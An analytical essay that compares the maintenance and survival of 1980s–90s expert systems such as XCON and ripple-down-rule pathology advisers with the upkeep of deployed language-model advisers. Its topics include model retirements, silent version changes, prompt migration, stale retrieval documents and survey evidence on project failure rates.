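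Digital then added a second advisory program, XSEL, which helped sales representatives choose a processor, memory, software and disk drives to suit a customer, and passed the order to XCON for the remaining details. Although the two programs worked on the same products, the people who maintained XCON had no time for XSEL, so Digital had to train more people. Each person who would be allowed to change the rules took about a year of formal training, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

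McDermott and Polit put no figure on XCON's savings, and the numbers usually quoted are second-hand. Middlesex University's course notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit XCON with 80,000 orders by 1986, 95% to 98% accuracy and savings of $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text reports Digital's own claim of about $40 million a year and adds that the program cost many millions. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated. If the 80,000 orders were spread over six or seven years, $25 million a year would be about $2,000 an order, or less if volumes were rising, which is not absurd for machines of this size. Digital kept paying for the program for most of a decade, which is probably better evidence that it was useful than either figure.

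### A thyroid adviser

GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney from 1984, producing about 6,000 interpretations a year. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it reached about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. This happened even though thyroid disease changes much less from year to year than a computer catalogue does.

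In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) argued that the builders had misunderstood what specialists were telling them. They suggested that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it, and that the justification varies a great deal with the circumstances in which someone asks for it. The justification is accurate and good enough in those circumstances, but problems arise when an engineer writes it down as a rule for all circumstances.

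Suppose a wholesaler's credit manager is asked why a joinery firm is a better risk than a roofer with the same debts. She might say that the joinery firm has been trading for twelve years, which is a good reason because the roofer started last spring. If she were asked to compare the joinery firm with a sawmill of the same age, she would point to the sawmill's late invoices and not mention age. A programmer who heard only the first answer would give trading history too much weight in every later case.

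If Compton and Jansen are right, the builders needed to record the circumstances along with the specialist's reason, and more interviews or a better rule language wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Ripple-down rules

In Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, the expert never edits an old rule. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert adds an exception to the rule that produced the error. Gaines and Compton give an example from a rebuilt GARVAN-ES1, in which code numbers stand for the diagnoses. T3 and FTI are measures of thyroid hormone in the blood, and TSH is the hormone that prompts the thyroid to make more.

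- Rule A: if T3 is low and FTI is low, then diagnosis 32.
- Rule B, an exception to A: if TSH is high, then diagnosis 11.
- Rule C, an exception to B: if the patient is marked as sick, then diagnosis 15.

The program begins with rule A. If A's conditions hold, it takes diagnosis 32 as its provisional answer and checks A's exceptions. If TSH is normal, rule B does not apply and the answer is 32. If TSH is high, 11 replaces 32, and the program checks rule C, which may replace 11 with 15.

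The expert added rule C because of one patient, case 41. With only rules A and B, the program gave this patient diagnosis 11, but the correct diagnosis was 15. The expert compared case 41 with case 25, the only patient that rule B had diagnosed so far. The two records differed in three items, and the expert had to choose at least one of them as the reason for diagnosing the patients differently. The expert chose the item showing that case 41 was sick and case 25 was not.

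The expert had to say why one patient differed from another, which is the kind of question Compton and Jansen thought specialists answer well. The expert's answer also did not affect case 2, an earlier patient who was sick too but had normal TSH and diagnosis 32. In an ordinary rule set, a free-standing rule that gave diagnosis 15 to sick patients would also have matched case 2. Here the program never reaches rule C for case 2, because rule B fails first.

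Preston, Compton and colleagues describe a further safeguard in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The program keeps every case that prompted a rule and rejects any new rule that would change the conclusion for one of those cases. They say this is not complete validation, since it protects only the stored cases.

Experts may add a new item of data when the existing data don't distinguish two cases. The wholesaler could add a field for a bankrupt main customer, but only after someone noticed that an approval was wrong. Ripple-down rules make it easy to correct an error that someone has noticed, but they leave unnoticed errors in place.

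The rebuilt thyroid program needed about 550 rules, simpler than the original 650, and the rate of writing them rose from about two a day to ten an hour, a fortyfold gain assuming an eight-hour day. Some of that gain surely came from doing the job a second time, with cases and diagnoses already on file. XCON's 1980 rewrite offers a rough check, since it also went over familiar ground but used ordinary rules. It produced 500 rules in about four person-months, or about six per person per working day. This suggests that a second attempt might account for a threefold gain and the method for much of the rest, though the two domains are too different for the comparison to be strong evidence.

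### PEIRS

The Sydney group's next system, PEIRS, went into routine use in May 1991 in the chemical pathology department of St Vincent's Hospital. It wrote comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. A pathologist also wrote the rules, without help from a programmer or knowledge engineer. PEIRS started with about 200 rules. When a comment was wrong, he added a rule, and within a few years there were 2,000 or more.

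PEIRS had solved the problem that made XCON expensive, but it went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS or receive its comments.

*Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, a 1990s list of such programs, dates the shutdown of PEIRS to 1994. Its entry, last updated in October 1995, treats the loss as temporary, explaining that the new hospital system was still settling in and that someone would need to build a connection once it was stable. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a later book on the method, gives 1995 as the end and mentions no return. PEIRS stopped because it had no connection to the new system, not because anyone had decided its advice was bad. The people who bought the new system had other priorities, and the pathologist, who could add a rule to PEIRS in minutes, was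 not able to build the connection.

Any adviser that works from an organisation's own data can need this kind of upkeep, whether or not it uses rules, and that includes a language model that reads the company's files. The upkeep is also easy to leave out of a budget, because the cost arises when another department changes its software.

### Sixteen thousand rules

Members of the PEIRS group later founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to other laboratories. In 2006 Compton and colleagues described a laboratory where pathologists added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the software interpreted six million cases. That is about 26 rules per working day, more than twice XCON's rate of change in 1987. According to the appendix on industrial applications, the median time for a pathologist to add a rule is a minute or two, so 26 rules take less than an hour.

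This is the best evidence that hand-written knowledge can stay manageable as it grows. Smaller systems show the same pattern. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, and its owners spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year.

Three features of the work made this possible. The inputs were laboratory measurements in fixed fields. There were thousands of cases, about 375 for every new rule, so a gap in the rules would soon show up. The person who noticed a wrong comment was a specialist who could say at once what was wrong with it. By contrast, a board may consider an acquisition twice in a decade, with different facts each time.

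The figures also measure activity rather than accuracy. A rule is added when a pathologist notices a bad or missing comment, so the count of 16,000 rules doesn't show how many such comments pathologists missed. In PEIRS, a pathologist checked the comments before they went out. Across the company's customers, over 80% of patient-specific reports now go out with no human check. That may be reasonable for routine results that the rules have handled correctly thousands of times, but it removes the step where someone would discover a silent failure.

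In one case from the same appendix, hand-written rules were less brittle than statistical methods, contrary to the usual view. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules, two statistical methods and a commercial tool on the task of cleaning up Indian street addresses. All of them did about equally well on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data. On addresses from the whole of India the rules did much better, presumably because their writers knew what an address should look like, while the statistical methods had learned only from one region's addresses. Those methods were far simpler than a current language model, which has been trained on addresses from everywhere.

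### Accounts by the builders

Nearly everything known about these systems comes from people who built them. McDermott wrote XCON's first version, Polit worked for Digital, and members of the company's team wrote *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), which looks back over a decade of the work. Compton holds a small stake in the company that sells ripple-down rules, as disclosed in the account of their use in industry. Even the outside account from AT&T uses Digital's figure for XCON's rate of change.

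Insiders who write case histories know things that no outsider could reconstruct, such as how long a new maintainer took to learn the language or why the plant managers were annoyed. Their accounts are most believable where the facts embarrass them. McDermott, for example, had no reason to invent problem reports on 40% of orders, or his own bad guess about how much knowledge the program still needed.

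Some of the researchers who wrote frankly about these problems were also presenting a remedy. Soloway and colleagues described how hard XCON had become to change in a paper about the language that was supposed to fix it, and the Sydney group described GARVAN-ES1's troubles while introducing ripple-down rules. The troubles were probably real, since two groups with different systems and remedies reported much the same thing. But researchers presenting a remedy have little reason to play down the problem, so its size is less certain than its existence.

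Builders' accounts of expert systems are weakest on what would have happened without the systems. Nobody ran half of Digital's plants without XCON for a year and compared them with the rest, and nobody seems to have published the technical editors' error rate on the same orders. A handful of histories also can't show how many expert systems were quietly dropped, because companies rarely write articles about programs they have switched off. In all but one of the industrial uses of ripple-down rules listed in the appendix, somebody who already had direct experience of the method was behind the project. Perhaps people need to try the method to see its value, or perhaps a system stays in use because of an enthusiast on the spot, and the method matters less than its inventors think.

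Glenn Edwards, a pathologist and the contact for PEIRS in the 1990s, was running Pacific Knowledge Systems by 2000. In a trade-press article, *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (Skjei, 2000), he acknowledged a tension between what the technology had promised for 20 or 30 years and what it had achieved in real use, and remarked on how few commercial products had appeared. This is a notable concession from a vendor, although he was also describing a gap in the market.

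Users' own reports of how often they consult a system may also be unreliable. ACORN, a program in routine use at Westminster Hospital in London from 1987 to 1990, helped senior nurses decide which patients with chest pain needed the coronary care unit. Its 15 users said that they consulted it in 77% of eligible cases, but a search of the hospital's patient records found unequivocal evidence of use in 23%.

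## Records of change in deployed language models

Digital's staff changed about half of XCON's rules each year because the company's products kept changing. A language-model adviser has no such rules, so its owner either avoids that maintenance or does it on other parts of the system. Most organisations rent the model from a supplier, write its instructions themselves, and keep the documents that the retrieval system searches. If the supplier replaces the model, the instructions and tests may not suit the new one. The documents may also go out of date or contradict each other.

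### Models with an end date

The supplier decides when to retire a rented model, whereas Digital itself decided when to change XCON. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, its list of retirement dates. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its general models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its full name. OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

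Requests to a retired model normally fail, so the customer knows something is wrong. According to Microsoft's *model retirements*, however, the company's standard services automatically move customers to a newer version. The adviser then keeps working, but possibly with a model that nobody in the organisation has tried.

For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. Two people then read a sample of 300 to estimate how many were genuine. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move was 39 days late.

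This doesn't mean that 82% of the programs were broken for weeks. Only 40% of the genuine late changes in the sample were clearly repairs to a working service, and some of the rest concerned software that probably had few users. Hospitals and banks may also plan better than the owners of public code. But a project that nobody ever repaired wouldn't appear in the data.

Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants service. Leaving that service required a rewrite, which may also have made people plan ahead. Experience helped less. Among the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner. Only 8% of moves went to a different supplier, so suppliers have little commercial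 reason to give more notice.

In about 8% of genuine moves, the model's retirement had caused a silent failure because the surrounding software caught the error and substituted another response. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the timber wholesaler's programmer had written "no concerns found" as the credit adviser's default reply, clerks could have read it for weeks after the model stopped running.

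### The same question to a different version

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on identical prompts. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 usually followed it, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four, the length of "[No]". Half of the numbers tested were prime, and the June version labeled nearly all of them composite, so its 51% accuracy is roughly what a program would get by always giving the same answer. GPT-4 had stopped responding to an instruction that users relied on, though it may not have become worse at arithmetic.

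Repeating a question can change the answer even when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June on 68% of the questions in a second mathematics test, far more than repetition would explain.

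Newer models change less dramatically. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. All nine of their comparisons included some questions that got reliably better and some that got reliably worse. In hard mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, with 17% of questions reliably better and 6% reliably worse.

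Those shares are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But models are also likely to answer a manager's difficult questions inconsistently.

It would help to know in advance which answers will get worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available when the model answers and found none that worked universally. An overall trend can also hide a change in one aspect of advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined models in emotionally supportive conversations and found that most model families improved with each generation, although GPT-5 was much less restrained about giving advice than GPT-4.1.

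All these comparisons involve versions with different names, but a customer can also get a different model under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine suppliers it examined offered versioned names, but only two published which version a general name like "gpt-5" currently referred to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through several versions.

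*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 from mid-August and early October on long conversations with vulnerable users. The model had the same name in both tests, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. The August results came from the benchmark's original tests, so a difference in testing could explain part of the reversal, though the same comparison for GPT-4o showed almost no change.

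In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, slightly less than one per service per year. None occurred in OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved models with public weights that other companies host.

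No supplier confirmed a change, although one replied that it made changes regularly. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for asking 100 exam questions an hour. The check shows only that something has changed, so the customer must still find out whether the advice is worse. It also needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace supplied them.

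### Instructions and tests that no longer fit

Someone at the wholesaler presumably tried different wordings of the adviser's instructions until the answers were right, and the final wording reflects how the model they had at the time responded.

The software company Tursio ran into this problem with a product that turns plain-language questions about a company's data into database queries. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report that the product's instructions passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models left out filters, invented column names, and treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. An invented column name causes an error that someone will notice, but a missing filter can produce a normal-looking table that lists the wrong customers.

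Rewriting the instructions for GPT-4.1 brought the pass rate back to 100%. In Tripathi and colleagues' simplified example, two formatting rules became eight, including "Infer implicit columns", which the old model had done without that instruction. This is a small return to hand-written rules, but the new rules describe a model's behavior, and a programmer can write them without interviewing a specialist.

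Tursio also built a set of 110 test questions to reuse whenever it changes models. It runs the set on the new model, rewrites the instructions behind each failure, and repeats until every question passes, then runs the older tests as well. Tursio had reason to expect more changes, because after it moved to GPT-4.5-preview, OpenAI announced that it would retire that model in three months.

When a product makes many calls to a model, replacing the model can break any of them. Tursio makes an average of 33 calls per question. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a typical business adviser that handles each question in five steps: a safety check, a classification, a rewrite, the answer and formatting. Each step has its own instructions to retest when the model changes. If each step still worked on 99% of questions after the change, and failures were independent, all five steps would work on 95% of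 questions, and all the steps in a 33-step product would work on 72%.

A new model version sometimes does worse only on format. Xu and Wu found that exact compliance with instructions fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences of format. A person reading the advice would hardly notice these differences, but a program expecting the word "refer" in a particular place might break.

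Tests of deployed models can become outdated. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood imagine a test that asks how many legs humans have and expects "two". A more thoughtful model answers that most people have two but some have one or none, and the test marks this as a deviation. Murphy and Underwood also point out that customers who can't rely on a supplier's quality must each check it themselves, and compare this to everyone testing their own food. In a 2024 survey they cite, half the practitioners did not monitor how their models performed in use.

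Few of the projects in Kim's data seem to have tested the replacement properly. 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, and 11% added a line of checking code. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers block each update until it passes predefined tests. This is sensible when the customer controls the version change, but a customer can't block a change that the supplier makes without changing the model's name.

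Suppliers also retire their testing tools. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would end its service for storing instructions and its evaluation tools on 30 November 2026. The laboratory advice system PEIRS ended because of a similar dependence on other people's software.

Reiter, a computer scientist, worked on two useful rule-based programs, one that wrote forecasts for a weather company and one that wrote reports for a hospital. In *Maintaining NLG Systems*, he recalls that both organisations stopped using the programs after his university group stopped keeping them up to date. He thinks that maintaining rules is laborious but possible with ordinary software methods, and that language models are harder to maintain because their owners can't control them finely, test them thoroughly or stop them changing. This is an informed opinion from 2024, with no measurements of upkeep for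 language models behind it.

### Stale and conflicting documents

Suppose a firm keeps 2,000 policy documents for retrieval and revises 400 of them each year, but 5% of the revisions never reach the adviser. After a year, 20 documents, or 1%, are stale. If each answer draws on three documents at random, about 3% of answers (1 − 0.99³) use at least one stale document. That is one or two a day if staff ask 50 questions a day.

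The stale share grows if nobody looks for the stale documents. Each year the firm leaves 80% of its documents unrevised and another 1% of the collection becomes stale, so a stale share of s becomes 0.8s + 0.01 the next year. The share is 1.8% after two years and 3.4% after five, and it levels off at 5%, when about 14% of answers would draw on a stale document.

Even the 3% in the first year is probably too low, because people tend to ask about what has just changed. If people asked about documents revised that year five times as often as the others, the figure would be 8%.

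Loading and checking 400 revised documents takes 100 hours a year, at 15 minutes each. A careful clerk can do this, whereas XCON needed trained rule-writers. Finding the 20 revisions that everyone missed is harder, because nothing in the model's advice shows that it is based on an old policy.

Retrieving a stale document does harm only if the model relies on it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official sources had reversed a position. They took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and asked them again with a genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

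Outdated evidence overturned more of the models' correct answers when the prompt told them to follow the document, rather than simply supplying it. The share rose from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model, both open. The wholesaler's instruction, "Follow the credit policy", is the kind of wording that raises this share.

The experiment may overstate the problem because the models received only the old document, while a real search might also return the current one. But it also understates the problem, because the newer answer was already in these models' weights, whereas a firm's private credit limit probably is not. With nothing to contradict the old limit, a model will almost certainly repeat it.

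Giving the models the relevant dates changed their answers only slightly. But stating explicitly when the old guidance stopped applying made Qwen's larger model switch to the current answer in all 50 cases tested, and Llama's in 47 or 50, depending on the layout. A label such as "valid until 31 March" therefore looks like an easy and effective remedy, but someone has to add it when the policy changes, so a revision that nobody notices won't be labeled.

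A firm may load a new policy and forget to delete the old one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a limit that changes from 30 to 60 days. Both versions are almost equally similar to any question about the limit, so an ordinary search can't identify the current one. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a retrieval system that tracks document versions. It reached 90% accuracy on questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

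Adding correct documents can also change existing answers. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) enlarged the collection behind a question-answering system and asked the same questions again, repeating each one to rule out random variation. In one set 40 of 400 answers changed consistently, and in another 5 of 200. Some changes may have been improvements, but an organisation that tests its adviser and then adds another department's files can no longer assume that the test results hold.

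### The case that upkeep has become cheap

Nobody at the wholesaler will write thousands of rules or spend a year learning a rule language. Most of the adviser's general knowledge comes from the supplier, which also pays to renew it. Moving a simple program to a new model is a small job. In Kim's data, the median was six added lines of code where the program only sent instructions to a model, 155 where it used retrieval, and 693 where the owner had trained a customised model. About 43% of all changes listed an AI coding assistant as co-author.

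The replacement model is often better too. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly from call-centre staff, and the company has to replace its models about once a year. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes its search for a successor to Claude 3 Haiku. Two candidates could not keep to the required output format. Of the other ten (one model is counted twice because it ran in two modes), seven were measurably more accurate than the old model on both sets of test questions.

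Verint's old instructions also worked well with the new model, and three methods of rewriting them gave no clear overall improvement. The company chose a model that was cheaper, faster and more accurate than the one it was losing. This went better than Reiter's worries or Tursio's failed tests would suggest, but the task was favourable because the system answers from texts that Verint supplies and graders can usually agree on what is right. Strategy advice has no comparable set of agreed answers, and a model's biases there need separate tests.

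Verint's results also show why a customer can't assume that a newer or better-known model will do better. Nova Micro, one of the ten, gave about 9 percentage points fewer correct answers than the old model on the company's own questions.

Language models can do much of the checking. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a model compares each new document with similar ones already in the collection and asks the user to settle any contradiction. The system could catch the conflict when a firm loads a new policy and leaves the old one in place, but it can't detect a revision that nobody loaded.

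At Verint, a language model graded the candidate models' answers, and three people graded a sample, which was the company's only way to measure the grading model's errors. On Verint's questions, the grading model passed about 90% of right answers (T) but also 38% of wrong ones (F). A model that answers a fraction c of questions correctly therefore gets a pass rate of cT + (1 − c)F. The difference in pass rate between two models is their difference in accuracy multiplied by T − F, here about 0.53, so a gap of 5 points in pass rate means a gap of about 9 points in accuracy.

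People need to grade each set of questions only once, because they can reuse their grades to calibrate another marker. Verint will need to do this because Anthropic retired the marker it used, Claude Sonnet 4, in June 2026.

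## Surveys of which systems survived

Verint's question-answering service outlived its original model, and Digital kept XCON for most of a decade, but single cases can't show how often advisory systems last. To find out, researchers have to list systems from one date and check years later what happened to each.

### Gill's telephone survey

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced what happened to the first wave of commercial expert systems. He started from a 1987 catalogue of applications built in the early and mid-1980s, located an important subset by telephone, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. If the losses came at a steady rate, about 20% of the remaining systems disappeared each year, and half were gone in a little over three years. This rate is hard to judge without the same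 figure for ordinary business software, since companies also drop sales databases and accounting packages.

Gill concluded that the most significant causes of these systems' short lives were managerial, not a failure to meet technical or economic goals. In these cases, users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted.

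The catalogue Gill started from probably left out many technical failures, because a program that never gave good advice was unlikely to be listed as a commercial application. His result therefore explains why working systems fell out of use, but it gives little information about how many projects failed earlier because rules could not capture the task.

Some of the managerial causes also had technical roots. Two of Gill's four causes, the loss of developers and bad handovers, are maintenance failures, and the difficulty of maintaining rules probably contributed to both. Losing a developer matters much more when a successor needs a year of training, as Digital's maintainers did, than when any programmer can take over in a week.

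User acceptance depended partly on how a system changed people's jobs. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) examined systems from the same period and found that the way a system changed its user's task was significantly related to long-term use. The theory it tested is that people are more willing to keep using a system that gives them more control or makes their work less routine. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) notes that such systems typically move some authority from experts to junior staff, and warns that a system requiring a major change in authority is unlikely to last unless the change is happening anyway. If the timber wholesaler's program lets clerks approve credit, the credit manager, who has to keep its rules correct, loses part of her job.

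Other studies of the period agree with Gill only in part. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises several of them. A study of 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person, linked success to the importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developer, but found no evidence that managerial backing had an effect. A person who writes a small program for their own department may not need such backing. A study of one anonymous company listed insufficient resources for maintenance among the main causes of failure.

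### What lasted at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues followed eight expert systems they had helped build at Nokia between 1986 and 1990. These were the group's most influential systems, so they are a favourable sample. Several were still in some kind of use more than ten years later, but often without the part that gave advice.

One of them, RFT, helped engineers design radio circuits. It had a graphical editor for circuit diagrams and design rules from experienced engineers, which were meant to let less experienced staff produce good designs. The editor was still in use in 2002. The rules were easy to prototype, but keeping them up to date became a problem, and automatic design proved too inflexible because engineers' goals change as they work. Users of Nokia's project planner mostly moved tasks by hand and made little use of its automatic scheduler. CabCon, which configured cables, never got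 beyond limited, mainly experimental use. Its rules could not produce enough variety, and users found its proposals clumsy to correct.

These are technical failures, though a telephone survey might well have recorded the circuit editor as a surviving expert system. Two other systems fit Gill's explanation better. Engineers used DXCON to configure several hundred telephone exchange deliveries, and stopped using it when that business became less important to Nokia. MATIAS, which analysed farm loans for a Finnish bank, had a few thousand rules and was hard to check and maintain, although most of its knowledge already existed in loan policy documents. A bank could now give those documents directly to a language model.

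### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the number of working expert systems range from a few dozen to several thousand, partly because the number grew. Buchanan (1986), one of MYCIN's developers, listed about sixty that had reached field tests or routine use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published papers on 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later.

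However, the 440 is a count of publications. It includes any system that someone described as working, even one that its owner dropped in 1990. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues at the research firm Ovum found that, as recently as mid-1987, financial services systems that people quoted as operational were often still on trial. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for systems in actual use and found few, although they noted that others might have gone unreported.

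Many unreported systems probably survived. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a survey for the Alvey Directorate, a British government research programme, by visiting companies they expected to have interesting experience. *Expert systems in UK business* reported that the closer a project came to giving a competitive advantage, the more its owner restricted the details. The literature therefore probably misses valuable systems, as well as small ones that nobody bothered to write up. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that the United States had several hundred medium-sized to large applications and several thousand smaller ones. The newsletter relied largely on what vendors and selected users told it, called its method less than scientific, and said its past figures had usually been a little high. If the estimate is roughly right,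 the 440 published systems were a small fraction of the total.

Survey results also depend on who is surveyed. Stone and Good (1995), in *Expert systems in the marketing organization*, surveyed 117 marketing executives, and every respondent they examined reported successful use. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports a survey of 74 knowledge engineers, who had their jobs because their employers had chosen to build such systems. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed British organisations and found very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles.

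The British evidence from a decade earlier is similar. Among the companies D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins visited, the most experienced had eight to twelve working systems, a slightly larger group had two to five, and some well-known companies had none. Most systems were simple and had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build. Practitioners considered upkeep a serious responsibility but far less work than maintaining a large conventional business program, which suggests that XCON's heavy upkeep may not have been typical. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) also found only a few successful large systems but many small ones that brought benefits.

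So the modest and the enthusiastic survey results are mostly compatible, because a few thousand small programs could be useful to their owners and still be rare among companies as a whole. But a count on one date doesn't show how long systems last. Johnson and colleagues found working expert systems at 19 of 29 leading banks in 1988, and at least seven of the 12 banks they studied closely had started using theirs within the past year.

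### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure about language-model projects, that 95% of company pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report from MIT's NANDA project. The report draws on a review of over 300 public AI initiatives, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune (2025), which helped to spread the figure, instead reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees.

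The report gives several meanings to the 5% that supposedly succeed. In one place it is the share of pilots that extract millions in value, and in another it is the share of custom tools that reach production. The summary also says that 95% of organisations get no return at all. The clearest basis for the figure is a chart of how many organisations reached each stage, which separates general chatbots such as ChatGPT from task-specific tools.

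| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Forty percent of organisations never investigated a task-specific tool, another 40% investigated one without running a pilot, and 15% ran a pilot that did not succeed. Organisations that never ran a pilot therefore make up about 80 points of the 95% in the headline. Among those that ran one, a quarter succeeded.

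Even the estimate that a quarter of pilots succeeded is uncertain. Challapally and colleagues warn that sample sizes vary by category and that the figures come from interviews, not company records. If the percentages are based on the 52 organisations they interviewed, about ten ran a pilot and about three succeeded. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

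A task-specific tool counted as successfully implemented only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that staff used every day for a modest benefit would have counted as a failure. The research ran only from January to June 2025, while large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so some apparent failures may have been projects still in progress.

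Another passage contradicts the headline figure of 5%, reporting that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internally built ones about 33%. If both rates are right, the overall rate can't be below about 33%. A later chart labels almost the same numbers as shares of deployments, so it isn't clear what they measure. Challapally and colleagues also have an interest in the remedy they propose. They recommend systems that remember and adapt, and name NANDA's own framework among the technologies for building them.

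In the interviews, workers at over 90% of the companies said they regularly used personal AI tools, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. One lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool, but she drafted with ChatGPT because she could steer it. She would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it did not remember her clients' preferences or learn from her corrections. For complex work lasting weeks, 90% of users preferred a human colleague. They complained that the tools did not learn from feedback, needed too much context each time and failed in unusual cases.

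The first complaint is a kind of upkeep problem, in which the user has to correct the same mistake every day, and the last is brittleness. Both describe tools from before mid-2025, when suppliers were only starting to add memory to their products. The fieldwork ended before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the results are probably too pessimistic about current tools.

Shoham (2025), in *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, cites an Amazon Web Services study in which 6% of company projects reached production. This doesn't confirm the 5%, because a project can reach production without raising profit. Shoham, a co-founder of the developer AI21 Labs, was also arguing that companies needed a different kind of AI system. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) counts more than a million business customers, and Korst (2025), in *Accountable Acceleration*, the Wharton business school's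 third yearly survey of companies, describes use as mainstream. But a company can be a customer whose staff use a chatbot daily even if all its custom projects fail. None of these sources follows a fixed set of projects over several years, as Gill did, so they can't show how long a language-model adviser lasts once it is in use.

### Senator's comparison of the two booms

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-systems boom with the present one. He argues that the earlier boom collapsed because the systems were brittle, lacked common sense, could not learn, handled incomplete information poorly, and were expensive to build and maintain. He adds that many systems dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even an excellent diagnostic program saves the doctor little time. Strategy advice may likewise save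 managers little time if they spend most of their effort getting people to carry out decisions.

Senator also notes that expert systems partly disappeared into other software. Oracle and other database vendors built rule processing into their products, for example. A survey that looks for expert systems by name would miss this and understate how much of the technology survived.

He proposes three ways for a boom to end:

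- In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, and companies shut down pilots while funding dries up. He thinks expert systems went this way.
- In realism, expectations deflate slowly until people understand what the technology does well and use it as one component of larger systems. This is the outcome he hopes for and considers far more likely than the extremes.
- In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

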